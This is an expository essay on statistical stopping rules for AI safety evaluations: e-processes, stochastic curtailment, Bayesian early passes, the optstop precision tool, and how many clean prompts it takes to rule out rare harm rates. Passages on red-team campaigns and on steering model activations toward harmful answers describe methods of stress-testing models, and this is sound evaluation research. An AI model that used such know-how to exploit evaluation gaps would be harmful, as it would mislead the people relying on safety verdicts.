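With an e-process, evaluators don't have to plan in advance when to check the results. It is like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, prompt by prompt, that the model is safer than the null hypothesis allows. The odds are fair for a model at the 10% limit, so the gambler can't expect to profit from an unsafe model, no matter when they quit. Formally, an e-process is a nonnegative running score whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the null hypothesis that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An evaluator who passes the model only if the score reaches 1/α therefore has an anytime-valid test.

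The simplest score is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the gambler bets on a harm rate of 2% against the limit of 10%. Each harmless output multiplies the fortune by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Each harmful one multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, which cancels the gains from about 19 harmless ones. To keep the false-pass rate at or below 0.0576, the fortune must reach 17.4, which takes 34 harmless outputs in a row.

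The same device can handle tests that an auditor chooses along the way, as red-teamers do. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, observe that such tests cannot measure a model's average performance, because the auditor is looking for failures. They test two null hypotheses instead. The "model's null" is that the model meets a minimum score on every subgroup of inputs above a certain size. Rejecting it means the model fails. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will settle on a weak subgroup within a budget of m tests. Rejecting that means the model has passed this particular audit.

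An auditor can reject the model's null at any time, and in simulations on science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 observations. The auditor's null is much harder to reject early. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the m-th test, no anytime-valid procedure can pass a sound model more often than its permitted error rate. With an error rate of 5%, a sound model can pass early at most 5% of the time, which makes early passing close to useless. The limit exists because an auditor who has found nothing after ten attempts may still find something on the eleventh.

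They also tested a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In the science simulations, less capable auditors often passed models that did have a weak spot. These passes were mathematically valid, because the models had survived those particular audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence of safety. A pass certifies the model as a whole only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness, and the error guarantee does not establish that it would.

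### Predicting the verdict for an unsafe model

An evaluator can also predict the verdict without using a prior. Lan, Simon and Halperin (1982), in *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials*, proposed stopping to reject the null hypothesis when the finished trial would probably reject it even if it were true. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator calculates Q, the conditional power at the unacceptable harm rate. This is the probability that a model with that harm rate would go on to pass, given the results so far. The evaluator gives the model an early pass only if Q reaches a high threshold γ.

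The guarantee holds because Q is a martingale for a model at 10%, meaning that Q's expected next value always equals its current value. In the running example, Q starts at 0.0576, the chance that such a model passes the full evaluation, and changes with every output until it ends at 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. After 50 harmless outputs, for instance, Q is 0.616. Another harmless output would raise it to 0.635, and a harmful one would lower it to 0.450. These outcomes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the expected next value is still 0.616.

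Suppose that Q reaches γ = 0.95 in some fraction of evaluations of a model with a 10% harm rate. At least 95% of those evaluations would end in a pass if the evaluator let them finish. Only 5.76% of all evaluations of this model end in a pass, so the fraction that ever reaches 0.95 is at most 0.0576/0.95, or 6.1%. In general, if the full evaluation has a false-pass rate of α, stopping when Q reaches γ gives a false-pass rate of at most α/γ. The bound also holds for models with harm rates above 10%, because they do worse than the prediction assumes.

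*On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) points out that this bound holds for any number of looks at arbitrary times. To keep the bound under a chosen limit, the evaluator can make the verdict rule slightly stricter. In the running example, the number of harmful outputs allowed can only change in whole steps. Allowing four instead of five lowers the full run's false-pass rate to 2.4% and the bound, with γ = 0.95, to 2.5%.

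Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, revived the method, which they call "largely forgotten". That is truer of recent theory than of practice, since the manual for *The SEQTEST Procedure* in SAS, a standard statistics package, describes the method and passes on a recommendation to set γ at 0.8 or 0.9. Holmes and Walker extend it to tests with further unknown quantities, such as an unknown variance. The simplest computable prediction for these tests is no longer a martingale, so they simulate many complete studies under the null hypothesis to find the threshold that gives exactly the permitted error rate. The simulated threshold is also less conservative than the one from the martingale argument, at 0.88 instead of 0.95 in one example.

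The paper's main comparison is of power, the probability of detecting a real effect. In a simulated test of whether an average exceeds zero, planned for 500 observations, the fixed test had a power of 0.90. With ten extra observations allowed, the predictive test had a power of 0.91 and an e-process had 0.44. When the effect was real, the predictive test stopped after about 384 observations on average. The paper also reanalyzes a stroke trial with 19,397 participants, in which the prediction crossed 0.95 after 7 of the 15 months.

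E-processes can perform better than the figure of 0.44 suggests. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, report a similar comparison with 100 observations, in which the fixed test had a power of 91%. A likelihood ratio that had to learn the effect size from the data had a power of 47%, but one that used the true effect size reached 79%. Much of the loss therefore comes from not knowing the effect size. E-processes also need no planned maximum number of observations, so an evaluator whose result is inconclusive can keep testing.

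Koning and van Meer show that any valid fixed test has an anytime-valid version that gives the same verdict at the end. Their title slightly overstates this, because before the end this version usually gives only a value of Q between 0 and 1, which they interpret as progress toward rejection. If the evaluator had to abandon the suite after 50 harmless outputs, a new test could use the current value of Q, 0.616, as its significance level. The overall false-pass rate for a model that produces harmful outputs 10% of the time would still be at most 0.0576.

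The next table applies the methods to the running example. The evaluator looks at the results after every prompt and can stop early only to pass the model. A model that has not passed by prompt 100 fails. The e-process is the 2% bet described above.

| Procedure | Harmless outputs in a row for an early pass | Chance of passing at a 10% harm rate | Chance of passing at 2% | Average prompts at 2% |
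|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | None possible | 5.8% | 98.5% | 100 |
| Predictive probability of 0.95, uniform prior | 38 | 7.9% | 98.6% | 55 |
| Prediction at a 10% harm rate, γ = 0.95 | 73 | 5.9% | 98.5% | 83 |
| E-process | 34 | 5.0% | 91.4% | 53 |

Prediction under the null hypothesis almost exactly reproduces the error rates of the full run, but it saves only 17 prompts on a good model. The e-process saves 47 and has the lowest false-pass rate, but it fails nearly 9% of models with a harm rate of 2%, even though its bet is exactly right for them. The Bayesian rule is as quick as the e-process and fails very few good models, but it has a higher false-pass rate.

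### Whether the stopping rule matters

The two rules disagree most after 50 harmless outputs, when the Bayesian rule stops at 0.987 and the rule that assumes a 10% harm rate continues at 0.616. The Bayesian posterior mean for the harm rate is then 1.9%, which implies about one harmful output in the second half. The calculation under the null hypothesis keeps the rate at 10% whatever the first half shows, which implies five.

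A Bayesian will find this perverse because the calculation relies on a harm rate that the data have nearly ruled out. A model with a 10% harm rate produces 50 harmless outputs in a row only about once in 194 attempts. The defense is that Q is meant to track how often unsafe models pass, not to give the best forecast for the model at hand, so the rare unsafe model with a lucky start is the main concern.

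The evaluator also does not need to continue at this point to control the error rate. The e-process is at 71 after 50 harmless outputs, far above the 17.4 needed to pass, and Pocock's thresholds would pass the model too. These methods can allow the early pass because they are stricter with models that start less well. Prediction under the null hypothesis continues the evaluation because it is meant to preserve the original verdict rule, under which a model with five harmful outputs in 100 still passes.

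The deeper Bayesian reply is the stopping rule principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of results does not depend on the plan for ending the study. If the harm rate is h, the probability of 50 harmless outputs is (1 − h)^50, whether the evaluator planned exactly 50 prompts, checked the results after each one or ran out of money. The posterior is therefore the same too. Bayesians regard it as absurd that, under an error-rate approach, two evaluators with identical results may have to give the public different verdicts because one of them planned to check more often. In psychology, Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians, and others had already recommended the practice.

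This is correct if the harm rates of the models under test really do follow the prior. Among all models with a predictive probability of 0.95, 95% would then pass the full evaluation, however the evaluator chose when to look. But de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, varied Rouder's simulation and found that this protection can break down when researchers use default or pragmatic priors, as they do in most applications. They distinguish four types of default prior, for which the problem ranges from nonexistent to quite severe.

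The uniform prior in the running example is a pragmatic choice of this kind. If every model that reached the evaluator had a harm rate of 10%, only 62% of those with a clean first half would pass the full run, far below the stated 98.7%. The stopping rule principle doesn't correct for a bad prior, because it only keeps the evaluator's intentions from affecting the inference. People who rely on the verdict can check a false-pass rate more easily than they can check the prior.

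That is a good reason to publish the false-pass rate, but not necessarily to give up the Bayesian rule. An evaluator who commits to one look at prompt 50 barely changes the rate. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* also notes that when the schedule is fixed, exact calculation permits tighter boundaries than the α/γ bound. A guarantee that holds for any number of looks is worth the extra prompts it requires mainly when nobody can hold the evaluator to a schedule, for example when a dashboard updates after every output and the evaluator can stop at any time.

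## The case for stopping when the estimate is precise

Many evaluations do not end in a pass or a fail. An institute may want to know how often a new model completes a set of hacking tasks, so that it can compare the model with its predecessor or inform readers who disagree about how much risk is acceptable. It then makes sense to stop once the estimate is precise enough, whether it is high or low.

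Some stopping rules end a study when the data favor one hypothesis over another, and others end it when an estimate reaches a chosen precision. Pilditch argues that precision is the better goal for most evaluations of language models, because evaluators usually want to describe performance rather than test a hypothesis. The argument appears in the paper that introduces optstop, a free Python package that AISI released in August 2026.

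Statisticians made the same argument before AI evaluators did. *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013), a post on the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, compares the choice of when to stop to political polling. Pollsters sample until they reach a margin of error such as three points, and people would object if they sampled until one candidate was ahead. The post simulates 1,000 series of coin flips under each of four stopping rules, three that stop at a conclusion and one that stops at a set precision. When the coin landed heads 65% of the time, the precision rule did not overestimate that rate, but the other three did because they tended to stop just after a lucky run of heads.

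### How optstop decides

A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the prior and the data. By default, optstop uses 97% intervals and stops when the interval's width falls below a threshold δ. With δ = 0.05, the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The choice of δ largely determines how many runs are needed. In one set of three tasks with 1,500 planned runs, tightening δ from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the number from 117 to 608.

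The width rule applies to both items and groupings. An item is a single prompt or problem, which the model usually attempts several times. Once an item's interval is narrow enough, optstop skips the remaining attempts at it. A grouping is normally one model on one task. Once a grouping's interval is narrow enough, optstop skips everything left in it, including items the model has never attempted.

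The item rule needs a looser threshold than the grouping rule. Under Pilditch's formulas, ten identical results on one item still leave an interval about 25 points wide, so with ten attempts per item and a threshold of 0.05, the item rule never applies. There is good reason not to stop testing an item quickly, because *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores after a few attempts per prompt can have quite different failure rates when the same prompts are repeated many times.

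For a grouping with pass-or-fail scores, optstop uses a hierarchical model, which lets items differ while estimating what they have in common. If item i has success rate θᵢ and the model succeeds in sᵢ of nᵢ attempts, then:

sᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ), with log(θᵢ / (1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ and zᵢ ~ Normal(0, 1)

Here μ is the typical level of performance and σ measures how much items vary. The fit pulls the estimate for an item with few attempts toward the group's average. Optstop monitors the mean of the θᵢ over the items in the grouping. Graded and continuous scores have their own versions of the model.

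Some intervals narrow too slowly to reach the threshold, so optstop also has a stabilization rule. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the slope is close to zero and not becoming steeper. This can be attractive because running more examples may add little precision. On Arviv and colleagues' benchmark of vision-language models, going from 8,000 examples to the full 14,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 points to 2.7. According to AISI's announcement, a grouping that meets neither rule runs to its planned maximum.

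Finally, optstop has a safeguard for low success rates, because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts at a dangerous task may look incapable after the first 100. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with δ, so with the usual setting the true width must be below one percentage point instead of five. It also makes the stabilization rule five times stricter. In a simpler calculation with independent prompts and a uniform prior, if no attempt succeeds, the ordinary width rule stops after 68 attempts and the stricter one after 348.

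The safeguard applies only at the low end of the scale, because Pilditch regards rare failures as less important when a model can clearly do a task. But in a test for harmful outputs, the evaluator is looking for rare failures, so the evaluator must score a harmful output as a "success". If refusals count as successes instead, a fairly safe model scores near 100% and the safeguard never applies.

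### The validation

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten attempts each, or about 2,000 planned trials. The models completed every trial while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the score at that point with the full score from the same run.

The tool would have stopped early in every setting, removing between 57% and 97% of the trials. The average difference between the early and full scores was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.022. The tool would have removed an average of 95% of trials for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial, and 73% for pass-or-fail scores. The number of trials needed also depended on the success rate. The tool needed 318 trials for a model that solved about 5% of a set of hard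 math problems, and 815 for one that correctly answered about half of a set of science questions.

This is good evidence that evaluations with fixed budgets often include more repetition than an average score requires. It is weaker evidence about safety tests, because the nine settings used public benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and a difference that is negligible there can matter near a safety limit. In the setting with a 5% success rate, Pilditch's comparison of the same items showed that the full-run score could be anywhere from 1.0 point below the early score to 2.5 points above it. If the limit were 5%, that range could easily include both passing and failing scores.

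The lowest success rate was also too high to switch on the safeguard. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on synthetic data, raising its trigger from 1% to 10%. On data with a 0.65% success rate, optstop without the safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard's factor of five, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. The safeguard helps once it is on, but the 2.7% estimate is above the default 1% trigger, so the default settings would have allowed the same early stop unless the package checks the raw success rate instead. The stabilization rule has been tested even less. Pilditch loosened its tolerance a hundredfold to make it operate, and at the default tolerance it would not have stopped any of the nine settings.

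### What a narrow interval leaves out

A narrow interval can still miss the true success rate. Pilditch simulated pass-or-fail evaluations with known success rates and found that intervals meant to contain the true rate with 94% probability did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited data and the model's indirect way of estimating the population average.

A more specific cause may be that the monitored average is defined as the mean over the items in the suite, so its interval ignores the chance that a different selection of items would have been easier or harder. In Pilditch's simulation, the selection of items and the randomness of the ten attempts contribute equally to the variance. An interval that includes only the randomness of the attempts is too narrow by a factor of √2, so a nominal 94% interval would contain the true rate about 82% of the time, which is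 close to what Pilditch found.

The same gap is easy to miss when evaluators compare the early result with the full run. Pilditch replayed the pass-or-fail and continuous data in shuffled orders, and the early interval contained the full-run score in all 90 replays. Both scores came from the same items, so comparing them could not show whether those items were representative. A safety evaluator usually wants to know about the attacks users will try, not just the ones in the suite.

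The blog's claim that a precision rule avoids bias is also weaker when the harm rate is near zero. Doing Bayesian Data Analysis notes that a precision rule can bias an estimate if the interval's width depends on the rate itself, though the effect is slight unless the rate is extreme. Harm rates are often extreme. Suppose a model's outputs are harmful 2% of the time, and an evaluator uses a uniform prior, checks after every independent prompt and stops when the 97% interval is narrower than five percentage points. Without the low-rate safeguard, a quarter of such evaluations end at prompt 68 with no harmful outputs, while those with harmful outputs run longer, so the observed rate at stopping averages only about 1.5%.

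### Two rules applied to the same results

The running example is too small to illustrate the precision rule. With a five-point threshold, the rule would stop before prompt 100 only if the first 68 outputs were all harmless. The table therefore uses a larger example, in which the planned maximum is 2,000 independent prompts and a model passes if at most 100 outputs, or 5%, are harmful. It compares the precision rule with stopping on the predictive probability, using the same uniform prior and thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95.

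| Harmful outputs so far | Width of 97% interval | Precision rule | Predictive probability of passing | Predictive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 (40%) | 44 points | Continue | Less than one in a million | Early fail |
| 724 of 1,810 (40%) | 5 points | Stop | 0 | Failed long before |
| 18 of 367 (4.9%) | 5 points | Stop | 0.50 | Continue |
| 0 of 68 | 5 points | Stop | 0.97 | Early pass |

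When 40% of the outputs are harmful, the verdict is settled after 20 prompts, even though the true rate could still be from about 20% to 63%. The precision rule needs roughly 1,800 prompts because the results vary most when the rate is near one half. If the evaluator only has to decide whether to release the model, the prompts after the first 20 are unnecessary.

An observed rate of 4.9% causes the opposite problem. After 367 prompts, the interval runs from 2.8% to 7.8%, which is narrow enough to stop but includes the 5% limit. An evaluator who compared the estimate with the limit at that point would pass the model, although the full run would fail it about half the time. A smaller δ would not be a practical remedy, because separating 4.9% from 5% requires an interval of at most 0.1 points either way, which takes about 220,000 prompts.

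In 2013, a reader of the blog post asked what a researcher should do when data collection has stopped and the question is still open. The author replied that "undecided" is a legitimate result. That is reasonable for a scientist, who can just report the interval, but after a safety evaluation someone still has to decide whether to release the model.

Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades. In *Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing*, Thompson (2011) distinguishes tests that classify people as passing or failing from tests that estimate their scores. In a simulation of 10,000 examinees, a rule that stopped once it could classify the examinee was correct for 95.7% of them after an average of 38 questions, compared with 96.1% for a fixed test of 200 questions. In the simulations in *The stochastically curtailed generalized likelihood ratio*, Huebner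 and Fina (2015) shortened such tests further without losing accuracy by adding stochastic curtailment, the idea behind the predictive rule.

Thompson also explains that these tests need a maximum length because no number of questions would justify a confident classification of a person whose ability is exactly at the pass mark. The licensing exam for nurses in the United States normally stops when there is 95% certainty that a candidate is above or below the standard. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, a borderline candidate continues to the maximum number of questions, after which the 95% requirement no longer applies and the result depends only on the final estimate. In an AI evaluation, a planned maximum and a verdict rule similarly produce a decision on a borderline model, but they don't make the evidence any stronger.

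Stopping once the verdict is predictable can leave too little data for someone who later needs a precise harm rate. Suppose the developer of the model with 8 harmful outputs in 20 adds a safeguard, and the next version produces 4 in 20. Both versions fail. The harm rate may have halved, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be chance, so the developer cannot tell whether the safeguard worked. Similarly, a reader who thinks the limit should be 1% may not be able to tell whether a model meets it from an early pass on a test designed around 5%.

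An evaluator who needs both a verdict and a rate can combine the rules. Arviv and colleagues did this by discarding weak models early and measuring only the rest precisely. A safety evaluation could likewise stop as soon as a fail is nearly certain, but keep testing a model that will probably pass until its harm rate is known to a stated precision. This uses the extra prompts on the models that will reach the public. If the developer of a failed model needs a baseline for repairs, the evaluator can continue that run too. Evaluators can use existing software to try such a rule before relying on it. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes an interface in its Inspect evaluation software that accepts a custom stopping rule and logs every sample it skips, and optstop's shadow mode lets an evaluator compare early and full results without losing data.

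## The case for running every planned test

Predictive probabilities, group sequential tests and precision rules are ways to run fewer tests than planned. The case against them is that many safety suites are already too small to detect the harms that matter most. A model that gives out instructions for a nerve agent once in 100,000 requests will almost certainly pass a suite of a few hundred prompts, whether or not the evaluator stops early. On this view, an evaluator with budget to spare should use it to search harder for failures.

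In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result (one with no harmful outputs) can establish. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies may benefit if developers decide they need more thorough tests. But the mathematics is elementary, and anyone can check it.

### What a clean result can establish

If the prompts are independent and the true harm rate is h, all n outputs are harmless with probability (1 − h)^n. A model with a 1% harm rate produces no harmful outputs on 299 prompts slightly less than 5% of the time, so a run of 299 prompts with no harmful outputs rules out a 1% rate at the 5% level. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many prompts. The last column of the table uses 520 prompts because that is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

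| Harm rate to rule out | Clean prompts needed | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so none of them can rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. On AILuminate, a larger suite, 12,000 clean responses would rule out a failure rate of 0.025% if the prompts were independent, but only for all its hazards combined.

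Harm rates this low do occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) used a grader model to check ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates for 11 kinds of disallowed content ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 responses for self-harm to 110 for sexual content. Ruling out the self-harm rate at the 5% level would take about 81,000 prompts from the same traffic with no failures. Red-team prompts should find failures faster because they are written to provoke them. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the prompts in OpenAI's hardest harassment set, compared with 63 per 100,000 responses in ordinary use. Using red-team prompts is the best reply to Kaur's figures, but it depends on knowing which prompts provoke the failure.

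Kaur also measures how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The probability of a clean run of 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher one at 44%. Rates this close are hard to tell apart, but even comparing the 0.1% rate with a model that never fails gives a ratio of 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

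For any fixed budget, there is a harm rate below which a clean result provides little useful evidence. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as the feasible maximum and requires a clean result to be at least twice as likely at half a given harm rate as at the full rate. The lowest rate that meets this standard is ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 harmful outputs per 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 is a judgment about cost, and ten times as many tests would lower the minimum rate tenfold. A million tests would still be too few for the rarest catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

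Kaur is more positive about common harms, but the argument there is weaker. For 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when the higher of the two rates being compared is above about 0.13%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate. But a single harmful output is also more probable at the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a rate of 1% would normally produce about five. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure can count in a model's favor. Both results are therefore evidence for the lower rate in this example, so comparing them doesn't show that good news outweighs bad.

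### Predicting a clean run

Suppose an evaluator sets N = 299 and passes the model only if every output is harmless. One harmful output then ends the evaluation at once, because a pass has become impossible. An early pass takes much longer. Under the uniform prior, after k harmless outputs in a row, the chance that the next one is harmless is (k + 1)/(k + 2), a formula of Laplace's known as the rule of succession. To get the chance that the rest of the run is clean after n harmless outputs, the evaluator multiplies these fractions from k = n to k = N − 1:

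(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × N/(N + 1) = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

In the product, each denominator cancels the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. After 150 harmless outputs, the predictive probability is 151/300, or about one half. It reaches 0.95 only after 284 harmless outputs. An early pass therefore skips only 15 of the 299 planned prompts, which gives someone who wants every planned test to run little reason to object.

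Philosophers objected to the same formula a century ago. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that, on this reasoning, a general law could hardly ever become probable. Harold Jeffreys later recalled that a law would not become probable until "nearly the whole of the class had been sampled". In a passage quoted in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), he called the analysis "quite inadequate" to explain people's confidence in general laws. Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the law some probability from the start. Scientists may need that change, but a safety evaluator may prefer the original formula because it requires much more testing before a general law becomes probable.

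However, the slowness comes from the prior. Before the first prompt, the uniform prior gives the model only one chance in 300 of a clean run, while other defensible priors give it a much higher chance. Williams and colleagues use a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for categories in which they counted no failures, since it adds less to the data than the uniform prior. A Beta(0.1, 1) prior puts half its probability on harm rates below about 0.1%. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) describes the mixed prior that Jeffreys used. In this setting, it assigns a probability of one half to the model never producing a harmful output and spreads the other half evenly over all harm rates.

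| Prior | Chance of a clean run, before testing | Harmless outputs needed for an early pass | Chance that a model with a 1% harm rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.3% | 284 | 5.8% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 3.3% | 270 | 6.6% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 54% | 179 | 17% |
| Half on "never harmful" | 50% | 17 | 84% |
| Any prior, with no early pass | Depends on the prior | 299 | 5.0% |

The last two priors give similar initial probabilities of a clean run but lead testing to stop at very different points. Beta(0.1, 1) spreads probability over many small harm rates, all of which allow a failure late in the run. The mixed prior concentrates probability on a rate of exactly zero, which rules out a late failure, so a short series of harmless outputs is enough to make a clean finish look almost certain.

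The evaluator chose 299 prompts so that a model with a 1% harm rate would pass at most 5% of the time. Under the mixed prior, such a model passes 84% of the time, so the prior has in effect replaced the test. The belief behind that prior is also hard to defend for language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their safeguards. When each model answered each request once, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one request and Llama-3.1-8B to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each request, Olmo had answered 18% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Llama 74%. These results give no reason to think that a model that looks harmless in one pass through a suite has a harm rate of zero, though the rate may be low.

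The uniform prior is no more accurate, but it is safe to use here because it gives high harm rates so much weight. That protection is fragile, because evaluators who learn more about real harm rates will have good reasons to adopt priors that give more weight to low ones, and those priors allow an earlier pass. This strengthens the case for requiring an early pass to hold under a skeptical prior too. An evaluator should also publish the harm rate that the clean prompts rule out on their own. At the 5% level, that rate is 1.05% after 284 prompts, 1.7% after 179 and 16% after 17. Calculating the prediction at a fixed harm rate of 1%, following Lan, Simon and Halperin, avoids the prior but delays the early pass until prompt 294.

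### A predictable verdict and a well-supported one

Even with a good prior, predicting that a model will pass does not show that it is safe. When a harm is rare, a pass can be almost certain even though there is hardly any evidence that the model is safe.

OpenAI measured a self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 responses. If an evaluator is confident of that rate and plans to test 299 prompts from ordinary traffic, the chance of a clean run is 98.9% before testing starts. A rule that passes the model whenever the predictive probability is at least 0.95 would pass it without running any prompts. The prediction would probably be correct, but only because the suite is too small to catch the failure. Running all 299 prompts would most likely lead to the same pass and add almost no evidence, so the objection is stronger against small suites than against stopping early.

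An evaluator can check for this problem before testing by calculating the full suite's false-pass rate. If the highest acceptable harm rate is just under 1%, a clean run of 299 prompts is good support for a pass, and a clean run of 284 is nearly as good. But if a rate of 0.1% is already unacceptable, a model at that rate passes all 299 prompts 74% of the time, and no stopping rule can make such a pass convincing. Optstop's safeguard for low success rates doesn't solve this, because the 348 clean results it waits for can't rule out harm rates of up to about 0.9%.

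A large suite can also give a misleading pass if its prompts are unlike those the model will meet. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, the share of unsafe answers fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to 0.0% for GPT-5.4, but in ordinary use the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 responses. As Kaur states, a clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate for the kind of prompts in the suite, and a conclusion about other prompts needs an assumption that links the two. That assumption is especially doubtful for prompts written by attackers, who improve with effort.

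The FDA warns that stopping a clinical trial early for efficacy leaves fewer patients to check for side effects. Investigators therefore usually reserve such stops for very persuasive results or compelling ethical reasons, and the need for a minimum amount of safety data may rule out early looks entirely. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adds that readers will probably draw weaker conclusions from a trial that stopped because of its data than from one that reached its planned end. AI safety evaluations face a similar problem because one verdict often covers many kinds of harm. If an evaluator stops as soon as the overall pass is nearly certain, there are fewer test results for each kind, including those that are rare and severe.

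### Spending the savings on better tests

Research on AI agents provides good evidence that evaluators use too little compute on some tests. AISI found that tests with fixed token budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. It estimated that the best models, when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, could succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that would take a skilled human up to roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to roughly 14 hours. In an earlier report on work with the security company Irregular, AISI wrote that larger budgets had rarely changed results until late 2025, because many agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

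The benefit varies greatly between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger compute budgets than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
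| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gain in software engineering may be small because the usual budget was already large. That cannot explain the result for medical questions, where a budget some 600 times larger made almost no difference. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Except on the medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if any of up to 999 submitted answers was correct. This overstates how well a model serves a user who needs the right answer the first time, but it suits a test of danger when an attacker can easily tell whether an exploit works.

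"Budget" in these studies means the tokens allowed for each attempt, so the findings support longer attempts but not necessarily more of them. An agent might fail a hacking task 100 times in a row under a tight token limit but succeed with more tokens. After those failures, an evaluator could confidently predict both another failure and the verdict that the agent cannot do the task. Running more attempts under the same limit would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong verdict. An attempt with 50 million tokens can cost 20 times as much as one with 2.5 million, but an evaluator can pay for it with the savings from stopping early on parts of the suite where the result is already clear.

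Better sampling can also reduce the number of samples an evaluation needs. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations toward harmful answers, and sample its answers. They weight each harmful answer by how probable it is under the original model relative to the unsafe one. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

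If the same savings held for much rarer harms, Kaur's floor would drop from 1.4 per 100,000 to around one in a million. But Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm probabilities that low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and it estimates the risk of requests the evaluator already has rather than finding new ones.

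Finding new failures is the job of red-teamers, and Kaur's own analysis favors skilled red-teamers over longer lists of prompts. For example, a red-team campaign might break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, that result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure of the first kind. These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe models, the evaluator must run it against a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a campaign as a separate test, since a tester who adapts each prompt to the last answer has run only one trial.

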